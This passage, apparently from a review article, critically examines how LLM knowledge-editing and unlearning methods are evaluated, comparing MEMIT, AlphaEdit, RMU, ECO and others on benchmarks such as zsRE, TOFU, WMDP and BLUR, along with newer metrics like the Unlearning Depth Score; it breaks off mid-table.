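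This is probably because zsRE edits teach a model to answer with a bare name, and the reference answers are also bare names. The rate of exact matches rose from 0.2% to 5.2% over the same range, which fits this explanation.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

The choice of measure matters most when it changes which method a reader would pick. AlphaEdit makes a stronger promise than MEMIT, because it replaces the penalty with a constraint. Fang and colleagues collect the keys of facts to preserve in a matrix K₀, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and allow only weight changes for which

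ΔK₀ = 0

It follows that (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer retrieves the same values for those facts as before. The changes that satisfy this condition make up the null space of K₀. Hardly any direction satisfies it exactly, so the researchers treat a direction as safe if its eigenvalue (roughly, how large the preserved keys' components are along it) is below 0.01. The guarantee is therefore approximate and covers only the sampled facts.

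*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* compares the two methods after 2,000 edits made in a single batch. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE, the results were:

| Measure | Unedited model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits installed (%) | 38.1 | 92.3 | 90.8 |
| Teacher-forced locality (%) | 38.6 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| Top-1 overlap (%) | 100 | 46.0 | 32.6 |
| Top-10 overlap (%) | 100 | 71.6 | 63.8 |
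| KL divergence | 0 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

AlphaEdit scores slightly higher than MEMIT on teacher-forced accuracy for unrelated knowledge, and both score higher than the unedited model. Every comparison with the original model favours MEMIT, which leads by 13.4 points on top-1 overlap. MEMIT also installed slightly more of the edits, so its lead does not come from making fewer of the intended changes.

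This reversal is specific to one model and dataset. MEMIT does better on both the old and new scores for the same Llama model on CounterFact and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on zsRE. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT does better on teacher-forced accuracy, top-5 overlap and KL divergence, while AlphaEdit does better on top-1 overlap.

The result also doesn't undermine the main claim made for AlphaEdit, that it survives long sequences of edits. When Fang and colleagues made 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B in successive batches of 100, AlphaEdit installed 94.5% of them and MEMIT only 34.6%. The old scores readily detected damage on that scale. On CounterFact, the preference score fell from 89.5% to 67.9% for AlphaEdit and to 51.6% for MEMIT, close to the 50% expected by chance.

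The single-batch study also ranked ten editing methods on each of two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE. If some methods generally protect knowledge better than others, the two rankings should be similar. For Llama, the average rank correlation (tau) between them was 0.10 for the old scores and 0.82 for the new ones. But the 0.10 is an average of only two values, 0.28 for exact matching and −0.09 for a comparison of the preference score on CounterFact with teacher-forced accuracy on zsRE. The second value compares two different scores, so there is little reason to expect the rankings to match.

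Another problem is that four of the ten methods performed almost identically, so tiny differences often decided their order. But the new measures also ranked methods more consistently on the other two models, averaging 0.62 against 0.11 on GPT-2 XL and 0.72 against −0.18 on Qwen.

### How far to trust the new measures

The new measures also have weaknesses, because they compare only the first token after the question. If both versions of a model begin their answers with "The", top-1 overlap is perfect even if the answers go on to name different actors. Overlap is zero when one version begins with "MIT" and the other with "Massachusetts", although the answers agree. The researchers acknowledge the first kind of error and accept it to keep the test simple.

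Changes in how the model phrases its answers may account for much of the drift on zsRE. A model that used to start its answer with "The actor who played" and now starts with "Hugo" has a different first token but may be no less accurate. Top-1 overlap for MEMIT was 46.0% on zsRE and 76.8% on CounterFact, whose prompts are unfinished sentences that leave less room for rephrasing. An edit could also correct a mistake elsewhere, which would count as damage under the new measures. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) also counts any changed response as a violation of locality. That suits someone who wants the model to stay exactly as it was, but someone who only wants correct answers needs to know which changes are errors.

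The validation is also partly circular. The penalty limits how far an edit shifts the internal representations of facts that should be preserved, and KL divergence measures how far the outputs shift. The two would probably move together even if neither tracked the number of correct answers lost. It would be more convincing to have a judge compare the complete answers before and after editing and count how many got worse.

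A locality score should also be read alongside the success rate, because an editor that did nothing would score 100% on locality. WISE had the highest top-1 overlap on CounterFact for Llama, at 97.7%, but only 18.0% of its edits passed the test for the new fact, compared with 7.6% before editing.

*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids reference answers in another way, with a test that doesn't need handwritten cases. The test adds random noise to the numerical representation of a prompt, feeds the same noisy input to the model before and after editing, and compares the resulting internal states by cosine similarity. An unedited model scores 100. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scored 67.7 and MEMIT 65.3. It is hard to say what AlphaEdit's 32-point loss would mean to a user, because noisy inputs need not correspond to any actual question. The paper also introduces an editing add-on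 optimised on the same kind of noisy input, so success on this benchmark is weaker evidence for the add-on than success on other tests would be.

### Damage to general abilities

A locality question tests whether an edited model can still recall a particular fact, but it may not reveal whether the model can still summarise a conversation or solve an arithmetic problem. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four editing methods on three models, using eight such tasks, including reasoning, summarisation and sentiment analysis. A single edit with KN, which alters individual neurons, reduced LLaMA-1 7B's scores to nearly zero on all eight. ROME reduced performance more gradually as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, performance usually fell as the number of facts in a batch grew.

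They attributed the damage to excessive changes in the weights and proposed RECT, which keeps the parts of an update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. RECT reduced the side effects while retaining over 94% of editing performance.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) tested Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and concluded that editing has fewer side effects on larger models. Its results support this for ROME, but the damage from MEMIT did not appear to depend on model size.

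Some editing papers have since added tests of general ability. *SCAN* (2026) reports locality alongside scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Fang and colleagues used six language tasks, including MMLU, and found that AlphaEdit maintained the model's original performance through 3,000 edits, while scores with the other methods had fallen towards zero by 2,000.

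Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the stable results and then continued to 10,000 edits. On Llama 3 8B, the MMLU score (F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at deciding which requests to refuse on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. Most of that decline came after about 5,000 edits, beyond the range of the original tests.

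They also found a possible problem much earlier, after 2,000 edits, when the edited models wrote incoherent text even though the probability-based scores matched the published ones. They traced part of this to the published code for generating text. Replacing that code seemed to fix the output of the unedited models but not of the edited ones, and they could not determine whether the remaining incoherence came from another bug or from the editing. Whatever the cause, the usual scores for success and locality did not detect it.

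### Judging retrieved documents

General tests can also miss damage. Many deployed models answer using retrieved documents, which can conflict with the model's own memory. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested whether 1,000 edits affect which source a model relies on in such conflicts over unedited facts.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 174 questions that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently. Anand paired each question with passages of four kinds: one agreeing with the model's answer, one presenting a different answer as a genuine update, one stating it as a plain falsehood, and one backing it with an unsupported claim of authority. For each pair, Anand calculated a margin:

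M = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A large margin in either direction means that the model clearly favours one answer. A system could use the margin to decide whether to answer or abstain, provided that the model is usually right when the margin is large. To test this, Anand ranked the decisions by margin, computed the error rate as the system answered more of them, and took the area under the resulting curve, where smaller is better.

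The study's clearest case used a cautious form of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. After 1,000 edits, the MMLU score was still 62.75%, but the area under the error curve had risen by 0.107, compared with 0.005 for random weight changes of the same size. The error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2% among the quarter of decisions with the largest margins.

The unchanged MMLU score could hide a small real change. Every MMLU result in the study is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests a sample of only about 400 questions. The LoRA model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, also roughly tripled, from 9.80 to 28.96. When Anand added enough random noise to raise perplexity to 25.97, the area rose by 0.088, most of the way to the LoRA figure, although that noise also cut MMLU to 37.25%.

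The MEMIT results are better evidence that the harm is specific to editing. MEMIT raised perplexity only to 11.49 and lowered MMLU to 60.50%, yet increased the area by 0.102, more than the severe random noise did.

Anand then gave the models actual retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% with cautious LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. The test was deliberately hard, with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for every question, so accuracy might fall less with ordinary retrieval. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because on a second model, Mistral 7B, the increase in area with cautious LoRA varied from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the edits.

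Three of the five pairings of model and editing method in the study fell to roughly chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits. One was AlphaEdit on Qwen, which scored 27.5%, when guessing would score 25%. In all these runs, edit success stayed at 100% and the neighbourhood scores looked normal. AlphaEdit's collapse also depended on edit order and batch size, which papers seldom vary. It scored 51.75% with the same edits in another order, and 57.5% with batches of 200 instead of 100.

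## Unlearning benchmarks that keep forgotten and retained knowledge apart

An edit can be checked against the new fact, but unlearning has no such correct answer, because nobody can write down in advance what a model would say about a subject it had never read about. The ideal comparison is therefore a model retrained without the material to be forgotten. That model would still score above zero on questions about the missing material, since it could guess, reason from what it does know, and echo the wording of the question.

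Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, express the goal as a ratio. (This is not the Liu team that tested edited models on negated prompts.) For every measure m that an evaluator cares about,

E[m(unlearned model)] / E[m(retrained model)] ≈ 1

where E is the average over a set of questions. The ratio should be close to 1 for questions about the forgotten material, for questions about the rest of the training data, and for general questions, each taken separately.

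This comparison is seldom possible with a large language model. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that researchers often have no access to the training data, and that retraining would cost too much even if they did. So researchers instead use two lists of questions: a forget set, which the unlearned model should fail, and a retain set, which it should still answer.

In most unlearning benchmarks, each question covers either forgotten or retained material, but not both. Thaker and colleagues argue that this lets a method do well simply by telling the two kinds of question apart. Real questions are harder to sort, because a person can ask about both in the same sentence.

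### TOFU and WMDP

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the retraining problem by using invented data. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the researchers fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because these authors appear nowhere else, a researcher can make the ideal model with little compute by fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the remaining authors.

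The benchmark's main measure of forgetting uses that ideal model. For each forget question, the evaluator computes a truth ratio:

R = average P(wrong answer) / P(correct answer, reworded)

The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retrained one, and the p-value is the score. A p-value below 0.05 indicates a detectable difference between the two models. A separate utility score combines results on real authors, general facts and the remaining invented authors.

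Maini and colleagues tried four methods, and none reached 0.05 when used to forget two authors. One method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, making the correct answers to forget questions less likely. Another, preference optimisation, trains the model to answer those questions with replies such as "I do not know the answer", while continuing to train it on the retained questions.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which specialists wrote to come close to dangerous knowledge without revealing it. The retain set is MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. The aim is to lower accuracy on the WMDP questions to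 the 25% expected from guessing while leaving MMLU accuracy unchanged. The benchmark does not use a retrained model for comparison.

The same researchers introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes the weights to scramble a model's activations on hazardous text. Let h(t) be the original model's activation at token t in one chosen layer, and h′(t) the activation in the model being changed. RMU minimises

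average ‖h′(t) − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α · average ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖² on ordinary text

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight on ordinary text. The first term pushes the activations for every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, and the second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

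On the open model Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but most MMLU subjects have nothing to do with viruses or hacking. On MMLU's virology questions, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Li and colleagues reported this drop themselves and wrote that the method "unlearns too much".

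RMU worked better when the ordinary text in training was general Wikipedia articles rather than the harmless biology and computing texts collected for that purpose, apparently because training on text close to the hazardous material restored some of the hazardous knowledge. With Wikipedia, the hazardous and ordinary texts were far apart in training as well as in testing.

### How common the design is

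Thaker and colleagues reviewed the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public GitHub reading list to see how much the field relied on such benchmarks. Of these papers, 82% used a forget set and a retain set, 31% used TOFU or WMDP, and almost half used at least one of the five most common forget sets. Papers that used any of those five received over 80% of all citations to papers on the list.

Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a reading list reflects its curator's choices. The citation figure may also overstate the influence of the five sets. If the count includes the papers that introduced TOFU and WMDP, both from 2024, part of that share comes from researchers citing a benchmark because they used it.

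### Two questions in one prompt

Thaker and colleagues limited their tests to prompts an ordinary user might type, excluding garbled text, other languages and prompts tuned by an optimiser.

A modified version of TOFU combines two of the benchmark's own questions in one prompt, the first about an author to forget and the second about an author to keep. In one prompt, the first question was for the name of an author born in Astana in 1952, and the second was for the name of an author born in Accra in 1953. A model retrained without the data on the first author gave a made-up description of him and correctly named the second as Adwoa Ampomah.

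The model trained to forget through preference optimisation refused the whole prompt. The third method tested was ECO, introduced by Liu and colleagues, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A separate classifier checks each prompt, and if it flags the prompt as concerning material to be forgotten, ECO corrupts the prompt's numerical representation before the model processes it. In this case the classifier did not flag the prompt, and the model named both authors, including the one it was supposed to have forgotten.

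For all the joined prompts, Thaker and colleagues scored only the answer to the retain question, where they could separate it from the rest, using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the response in the same order. Preference optimisation and ECO scored well when the retain question came alone and much worse when it came with a forget question. In most failures, these methods treated the entire prompt as forbidden. Gradient ascent's scores barely changed, though its combined score (F1) was lower than the other two methods' scores on retain questions alone.

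This experiment would be stronger with an average score for the retrained model, or for the model before unlearning. Thaker and colleagues give only one example of the retrained model handling a pair of questions, and a model fine-tuned on single questions might do somewhat worse on pairs even without unlearning.

### A forget-set word among the wrong answers

The test on WMDP has that control. Thaker and colleagues took the MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the texts used for unlearning. An algebra question might then have three numbers and "SARS-CoV-2" as its options. They removed questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT" because "SARS-CoV-2" might have been a correct answer to them.

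The change should, if anything, make a question easier, because the new option is easy to dismiss. The original Zephyr-7B generally scored higher with it. The same model after RMU lost about 28 points across MMLU, falling to near chance. A version of RMU with extra adversarial training, meant to make the unlearning more robust, scored below chance in every reported category.

RMU's training objective may explain this. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes RMU as collapsing the representations of all forget-set text to a single point. If a word that is frequent in that text triggers the same collapse wherever it occurs, the model will have trouble processing the rest of the question. The Wikipedia articles used in training would have contained few harmless questions that mention a virus.

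The standard MMLU score correctly measures performance on the benchmark's questions, but it did not reflect this damage because few of those questions contain the words that trigger the damage.

### Passing by sorting the questions

Thaker and colleagues also showed that a simple filter can get excellent accuracy on TOFU. The filter searches the question and the model's answer for the full name of any author on the forget list. If it finds one, it replaces the answer with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that."

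| Share of authors to forget | Forget questions refused (%) | Retain questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 99.7 | 100 |

The filter's only miss was a question-answer pair that gave just the author's last name. The filter works because GPT-4 was told to put the author's full name in every question, and nearly every question-answer pair contains it. It would fail on a joined prompt, because the forgotten author's name in the answer would make it delete the part about the retained author too.

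However, these are not TOFU's official scores. The filter makes the truth ratio undefined, and a retrained model would not write a fixed refusal. The result is therefore stronger evidence against judging methods by accuracy on TOFU's questions than against the comparison Maini and colleagues designed.

ECO's result on WMDP is more troubling because nobody intended it as a demonstration. The classifier in the first version of the paper was trained on the benchmark's test questions rather than the texts supplied for unlearning. The testing software puts a line before each question that introduces multiple-choice questions about a given topic. That topic was generally a "college" subject, such as college biology, for MMLU questions, but never for WMDP questions. According to Thaker and colleagues, the classifier separated the two sets perfectly by relying on that line. When they removed it,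 the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

That figure applies only to the June 2024 version. In a later version, Liu and colleagues train the WMDP classifier on synthetic questions and hold back the real ones for the final test. With Zephyr-7B, they report 24.7% on the biology questions and an unchanged MMLU score of 58.9%. The revision addresses training on the test questions but not joined prompts, because the classifier still gives one verdict for the whole prompt.

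In the same paper, Liu and colleagues gave RMU a harder test than MMLU as a whole. They tried to remove the knowledge tested by MMLU's economics, law and physics questions while keeping the closely related subjects of econometrics, jurisprudence and mathematics. RMU removed the first three, but accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 74.1% to 37.0%. ECO left accuracy on all three related subjects unchanged. The paper compares its authors' own method, ECO, with a rival, but the result for RMU agrees with the damage to virology that RMU's designers had found.

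### Objections

The swapped-option test shows that unlearning caused the brittleness, because the same change slightly helped the original model but ruined the unlearned model's score. The joined prompts had no such control, so they support the point less firmly. The control matters because one objection to these tests is that all language model benchmarks are brittle, and even reordering the options can alter an ordinary model's score. Thaker and colleagues reply that brittleness is more serious in unlearning, where it can mean that private information gets out, than in tests of general ability, where it makes rankings noisy. That is true, but it doesn't show that unlearning caused the brittleness.

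A defender of ECO could also say that filters are a legitimate solution. If a company serves its model online and wants to keep it from discussing certain topics, it has no reason to prefer altered weights to a good filter. Thaker and colleagues agree, and say that filters may work better in practice than methods that retrain the weights. They built one for WMDP by training a simple classifier on top of Llama-2-7B. When it learned from the benchmark's supplied texts, which are mostly scraped articles, it sorted the test questions no better than chance. They then trained it on half of the test questions and evaluated it on the other half:

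| | Original model | RMU | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (lower is better) | 63.7 | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (lower is better) | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.8 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 49.4 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 |
| MMLU overall | 58.1 | 57.1 | 54.1 |

The columns aren't fully comparable because the classifier's results come from only half of the questions. Still, the classifier did about as well as RMU on hazardous biology and preserved virology, where RMU did the most harm. It barely reduced the cybersecurity score. A company could collect suitable training questions from its own users, so the need for examples doesn't rule out the method.

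Whether a filter counts as unlearning depends on the purpose. A filter offers no protection once someone has downloaded the weights, and it doesn't remove a person's data from them. The benchmarks fail to distinguish a filter that has learned to recognise hazardous questions from one that has learned to recognise the word "college", since both get equally high scores.

The benchmarks' creators also acknowledged the limits of their work. Li and colleagues warned that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Maini and colleagues devoted part of their paper to what TOFU leaves out, and they included questions at several distances from the forgotten authors because they expected damage to spread. Even so, Thaker and colleagues cite four later papers that judged unlearning on WMDP alone.

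### Mixed questions since 2024

All of these tests used methods from 2024 or earlier and models of about 7 billion parameters. Several of the same researchers then turned the idea into a benchmark. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, wrote joined prompts for four datasets: TOFU, WMDP, the Harry Potter books, and RWKU, which asks about 200 famous people. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the retain question survived in the unlearned model's response, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives their results for gradient ascent and for NPO (negative preference optimisation), a later method meant to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent can cause:

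| Dataset | Gradient ascent, retain question alone | Gradient ascent, joined | NPO, retain question alone | NPO, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| RWKU | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Gradient ascent's score again holds steady on TOFU but falls by more than half on the other three datasets. The TOFU score may have held steady only because it was already too low to fall much further. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on a similar measure before it was trained on any of the invented authors. After gradient ascent, the model in BLUR scored 0.32 on authors it was supposed to remember, so it had apparently forgotten nearly everything about them too. NPO started much higher and fell to about the same level on joined prompts.

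Like the earlier figures, these lack a baseline, because Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on joined prompts. The omission matters more here because a length limit on responses could explain part of the drop to a half or a third of the earlier score. Their measure compares the response with a full answer to the retain question, and some of their sample answers break off in mid-sentence. If the responses had a length limit, any model would have less room for the second answer. Hu and colleagues call the measure far from perfect for these prompts, and say that grading by an LLM judge would have cost too much at this scale.

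Hu and colleagues repeated the swapped-option test with terms drawn from a long list found in the hazardous texts, instead of using "SARS-CoV-2" every time. RMU's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a loss of 11 points compared with 28 in the earlier test, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the word. Accuracy changed by less than two points for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, and in some cases it improved. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make the hazardous terms less probable as output, which would help a model reject them as options. The weakness therefore applies to RMU, and perhaps to similar methods that scramble representations, but not to unlearning in general.

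They also wrote 50 questions that can't be split in two, such as how the Weasley twins from Harry Potter resemble Merry and Pippin from *The Lord of the Rings*. An LLM judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 for avoiding Harry Potter and for accuracy about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most answers got full marks for avoiding Harry Potter, but over 80% scored below 3 for accuracy. The original model's score is again missing, and it might not have been high, since in one sample answer the original Llama-2-7B says that the One Ring is not a physical object.

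It is also unclear how a model should respond to such a question. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is medically ordinary, but Botox is botulinum toxin, also a potential weapon. A model with its knowledge of bioweapons removed could reasonably answer or decline. Separate lists of questions avoid such cases, which makes scoring easy but leaves out the decisions that a deployed model would have to make.

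Some later work addresses the problem directly. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) uses the term retain-robustness for a model's ability to cope with harmless questions that happen to contain words from the forget set. Earlier studies had varied the data or the method, but *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept both fixed and varied how much the model's internal representations of the forgotten and retained domains overlapped. For the same amount of forgetting, the model with the most overlap lost about four times as much retained ability as the models with the least under RMU, but only 1.3 times as much under a method called WDR. The reported damage therefore depends partly on the model used, and some methods are much more sensitive to that choice than others.

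The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) repeats the criticism that widely separated forget and retain sets give overly optimistic impressions, and describes BLUR's joined questions as a way to test for this. Researchers still use the older benchmarks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) introduces a new method and, in its WMDP evaluation, measures accuracy on the hazardous questions and on MMLU.

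## Testing whether unlearning metrics detect remaining knowledge

Joined prompts and swapped options change the questions an unlearned model has to answer, but the score computed from its answers can also be misleading. A low score on the forget set may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or only that it has stopped producing it. To find out which of these a metric measures, researchers need to test it on models already known to have or lack the knowledge.

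Earlier work had no such models. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) ran a range of tests on Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model. The model did well on Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, but the other tests consistently extracted more knowledge of the books than a baseline would predict. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) compared five metrics by computing each one before and after attempts to recover the forgotten material. They preferred metrics whose values before and after these attempts were closely correlated. But a metric can be stable and still measure the wrong thing, such as how fluently a model writes.

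### Models with a known history

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) trained 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B to test whether unlearning metrics detect remaining knowledge. Only 30 of them learned about the 20 TOFU authors to be forgotten. TOFU's authors are invented, so the researchers could control which models had seen them.

The training text also varied in form. Of the models with the knowledge, a third learned it from the original questions and answers, a third from paraphrased answers and a third from biographies. Of the models without it, a third got no substitute text, a third were trained on the same questions with wrong answers, and a third were trained on biographies of celebrities. A metric that responds to format instead of facts will fail to separate the two pools.

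Their first criterion, faithfulness, is the area under the ROC curve between the pools. For each cut-off score, the curve plots the share of models with the knowledge that score above it against the share of models without the knowledge that do. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge outscores a randomly chosen model without it.

Suppose a metric gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three models that have the knowledge, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three that don't. Taking one model from each pool gives nine possible pairs. The model that has the knowledge gets the higher score in eight of them, so the area under the ROC curve is 8/9, or 0.89. A perfect metric would get 1, and a random one about 0.5. With 30 models in each pool, there are 900 pairs.

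The second criterion, robustness, is whether a metric that indicates successful unlearning still does so after the model is changed. One change is to store the weights at lower precision. This adds no information, so if the score rises afterwards, the metric had probably missed some remaining knowledge. The other change is to train the model briefly on the forgotten material. Any model learns something from this training, so Dorna and colleagues compared the rise in the unlearned model's score with the rise for a model that had not previously been trained on the material.

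They ran these tests on roughly 400 unlearned models, but excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness or that the metric in question did not count as unlearned. Different metrics therefore faced different selections of models. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. These are the results for six of the 12 metrics, including the best and the worst:

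| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | How much of the answer the model can complete exactly | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | Share of answer tokens predicted under teacher forcing | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | Probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased Probability | Probability of a reworded correct answer | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
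| ROUGE | Overlap in wording with the correct answer | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Min-K++ | Signs that a text was in the training data | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Extraction Strength, which Wang and colleagues had also preferred, came first. If an answer has T tokens and the model needs the first k of them before it can write the rest exactly, the score is

1 − k/T

A model that must be given the first three tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.7. The score depends on exact wording. If the model gets only the ninth token wrong, the evaluator has to supply nine tokens, and the score drops to 0.1 even if the model has the fact right.

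Exact Memorization, which ranked second, is essentially the same teacher-forced score that made failed edits look successful. Supplying the correct earlier words is less of a problem here because the aim is to find traces of knowledge, and the models without the knowledge provide a baseline for the score those words produce on their own.

Min-K++ is one of four membership inference metrics, which estimate from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. The other three scored 0.92 or 0.93 on faithfulness, but none of the four scored above 0.57 on robustness.

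None of the 60 reference models had gone through unlearning, so the faithfulness test doesn't cover the hardest case, in which a model still holds a fact but no longer produces it. Only the robustness tests cover that case, and they do so indirectly.

### Testing for knowledge inside the model

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that tests of a model's outputs can overestimate unlearning, because recoverable traces may remain in its internal representations. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes a metric for such traces, the Unlearning Depth Score.

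The method uses three models: a full model trained on all the data, a model retrained without the forget set, and the unlearned model. Each receives the same question and correct answer. At one layer, the researchers replace the full model's activations with those of the retrained or unlearned model, at the positions where it predicts the key words of the answer. The full model's later layers then process the substituted activations, and the researchers measure how much this lowers the log-probability of the key words.

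If the transplanted activations still carry the fact, the full model can decode it and the probability hardly falls. Activations from the retrained model show how far it falls when the fact is absent. For each layer, the researchers compute

erasure = (fall with unlearned activations) / (fall with retrained activations)

and limit the result to between 0 and 1. They then average over layers, giving more weight to those where the retrained model's activations caused a larger fall and ignoring those where it was negligible. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retrained model.

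In one example, the researchers unlearned the answer "historical fiction" by training the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". At layer 11, the retrained model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.838 and the unlearned model's by only 0.088, so erasure at that layer was about 0.1. The score over all layers was 0.209. The logit lens, a rival technique that decodes each layer's activations directly through the model's output layer, gave 0.801, which would have suggested that most of the knowledge was gone. Lee and colleagues think that unlearning had changed how the activations represented the fact, so that direct decoding could not recover it but the full model's later layers still could.

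To test the score, they used the same design, with 30 models that had the knowledge and 30 that did not, and added 150 unlearned models made with eight methods. They compared 20 metrics: the 12 from OpenUnlearning, four membership inference scores adjusted using the retrained model, their own Unlearning Depth Score, and three other measures of the model's internals. The Unlearning Depth Score ranked first overall (0.951), followed by the logit lens (0.902) and Extraction Strength (0.875).

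The metric that scored best in Lee and colleagues' comparison was therefore their own, and no independent results are available to confirm its ranking. Its lead in faithfulness is also small, at 0.971 against 0.947 for Truth Ratio, or about 22 of the 900 pairs. By comparison, the two studies' faithfulness scores for Exact Memorization differ by 0.08, even though both studies followed the same procedure.

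The new score uses the retrained model as a reference, which most of its rivals do not, but this alone does not explain why it won. The adjusted membership inference scores also use that reference and were no more faithful than the unadjusted ones. Access to the model's internals is not enough either, since CKA, which measures how similar two models' representations are, came last with 0.051 overall and a faithfulness of 0.648.

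Lee and colleagues also changed the definition of robustness. The original formula for compression penalises a metric only when signs of knowledge increase. But compression can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and the original formula treats that as perfect stability. The replacement penalises a change in either direction:

stability = 1 − |after − before| / (|after| + |before|)

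They made a similar change to the formula for further training. Among the 12 metrics that both studies tested, Truth Ratio fell from third place to ninth, and Min-K++ rose from last to eighth.

The new formulas may not be the main reason. ROUGE's score for further training fell from 0.48 to 0.20, which Lee and colleagues attribute to unlearned models recovering much faster than the retrained model learns. But the new formula penalizes fast recovery less than the old one, so by itself it would have raised the score. The different collection of unlearned models is a more likely cause.

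The Unlearning Depth Score has some support beyond this ranking. It gave 0.153 for a 1-billion-parameter model trained without 10% of the forget set and 0.496 for one trained without half of it. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 0.101 and 0.455. It can also show which facts survive. In a model trained to answer "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, while names, book titles and all other kinds of answer scored below 0.05.

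*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) requires a usable metric to work without a retrained model, since anyone who had one would not need to unlearn. Lee and colleagues found that leaving out the retrained model barely changed the ranking of their 150 models, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Without it, though, the scores have no fixed scale, so they can still be used to compare methods but not to tell whether any one model has forgotten enough.

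### Which unlearning method wins

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of three parts: forgetting, usefulness, and privacy, which measures how closely membership inference results match those for a retrained model. Lee and colleagues ranked the same eight methods with a similar score. The table shows six of them:

| Method | Forgetting, usefulness and privacy (2025) | Privacy left out (2025) | All three, settings also chosen for privacy (2026) |
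|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| AltPO | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
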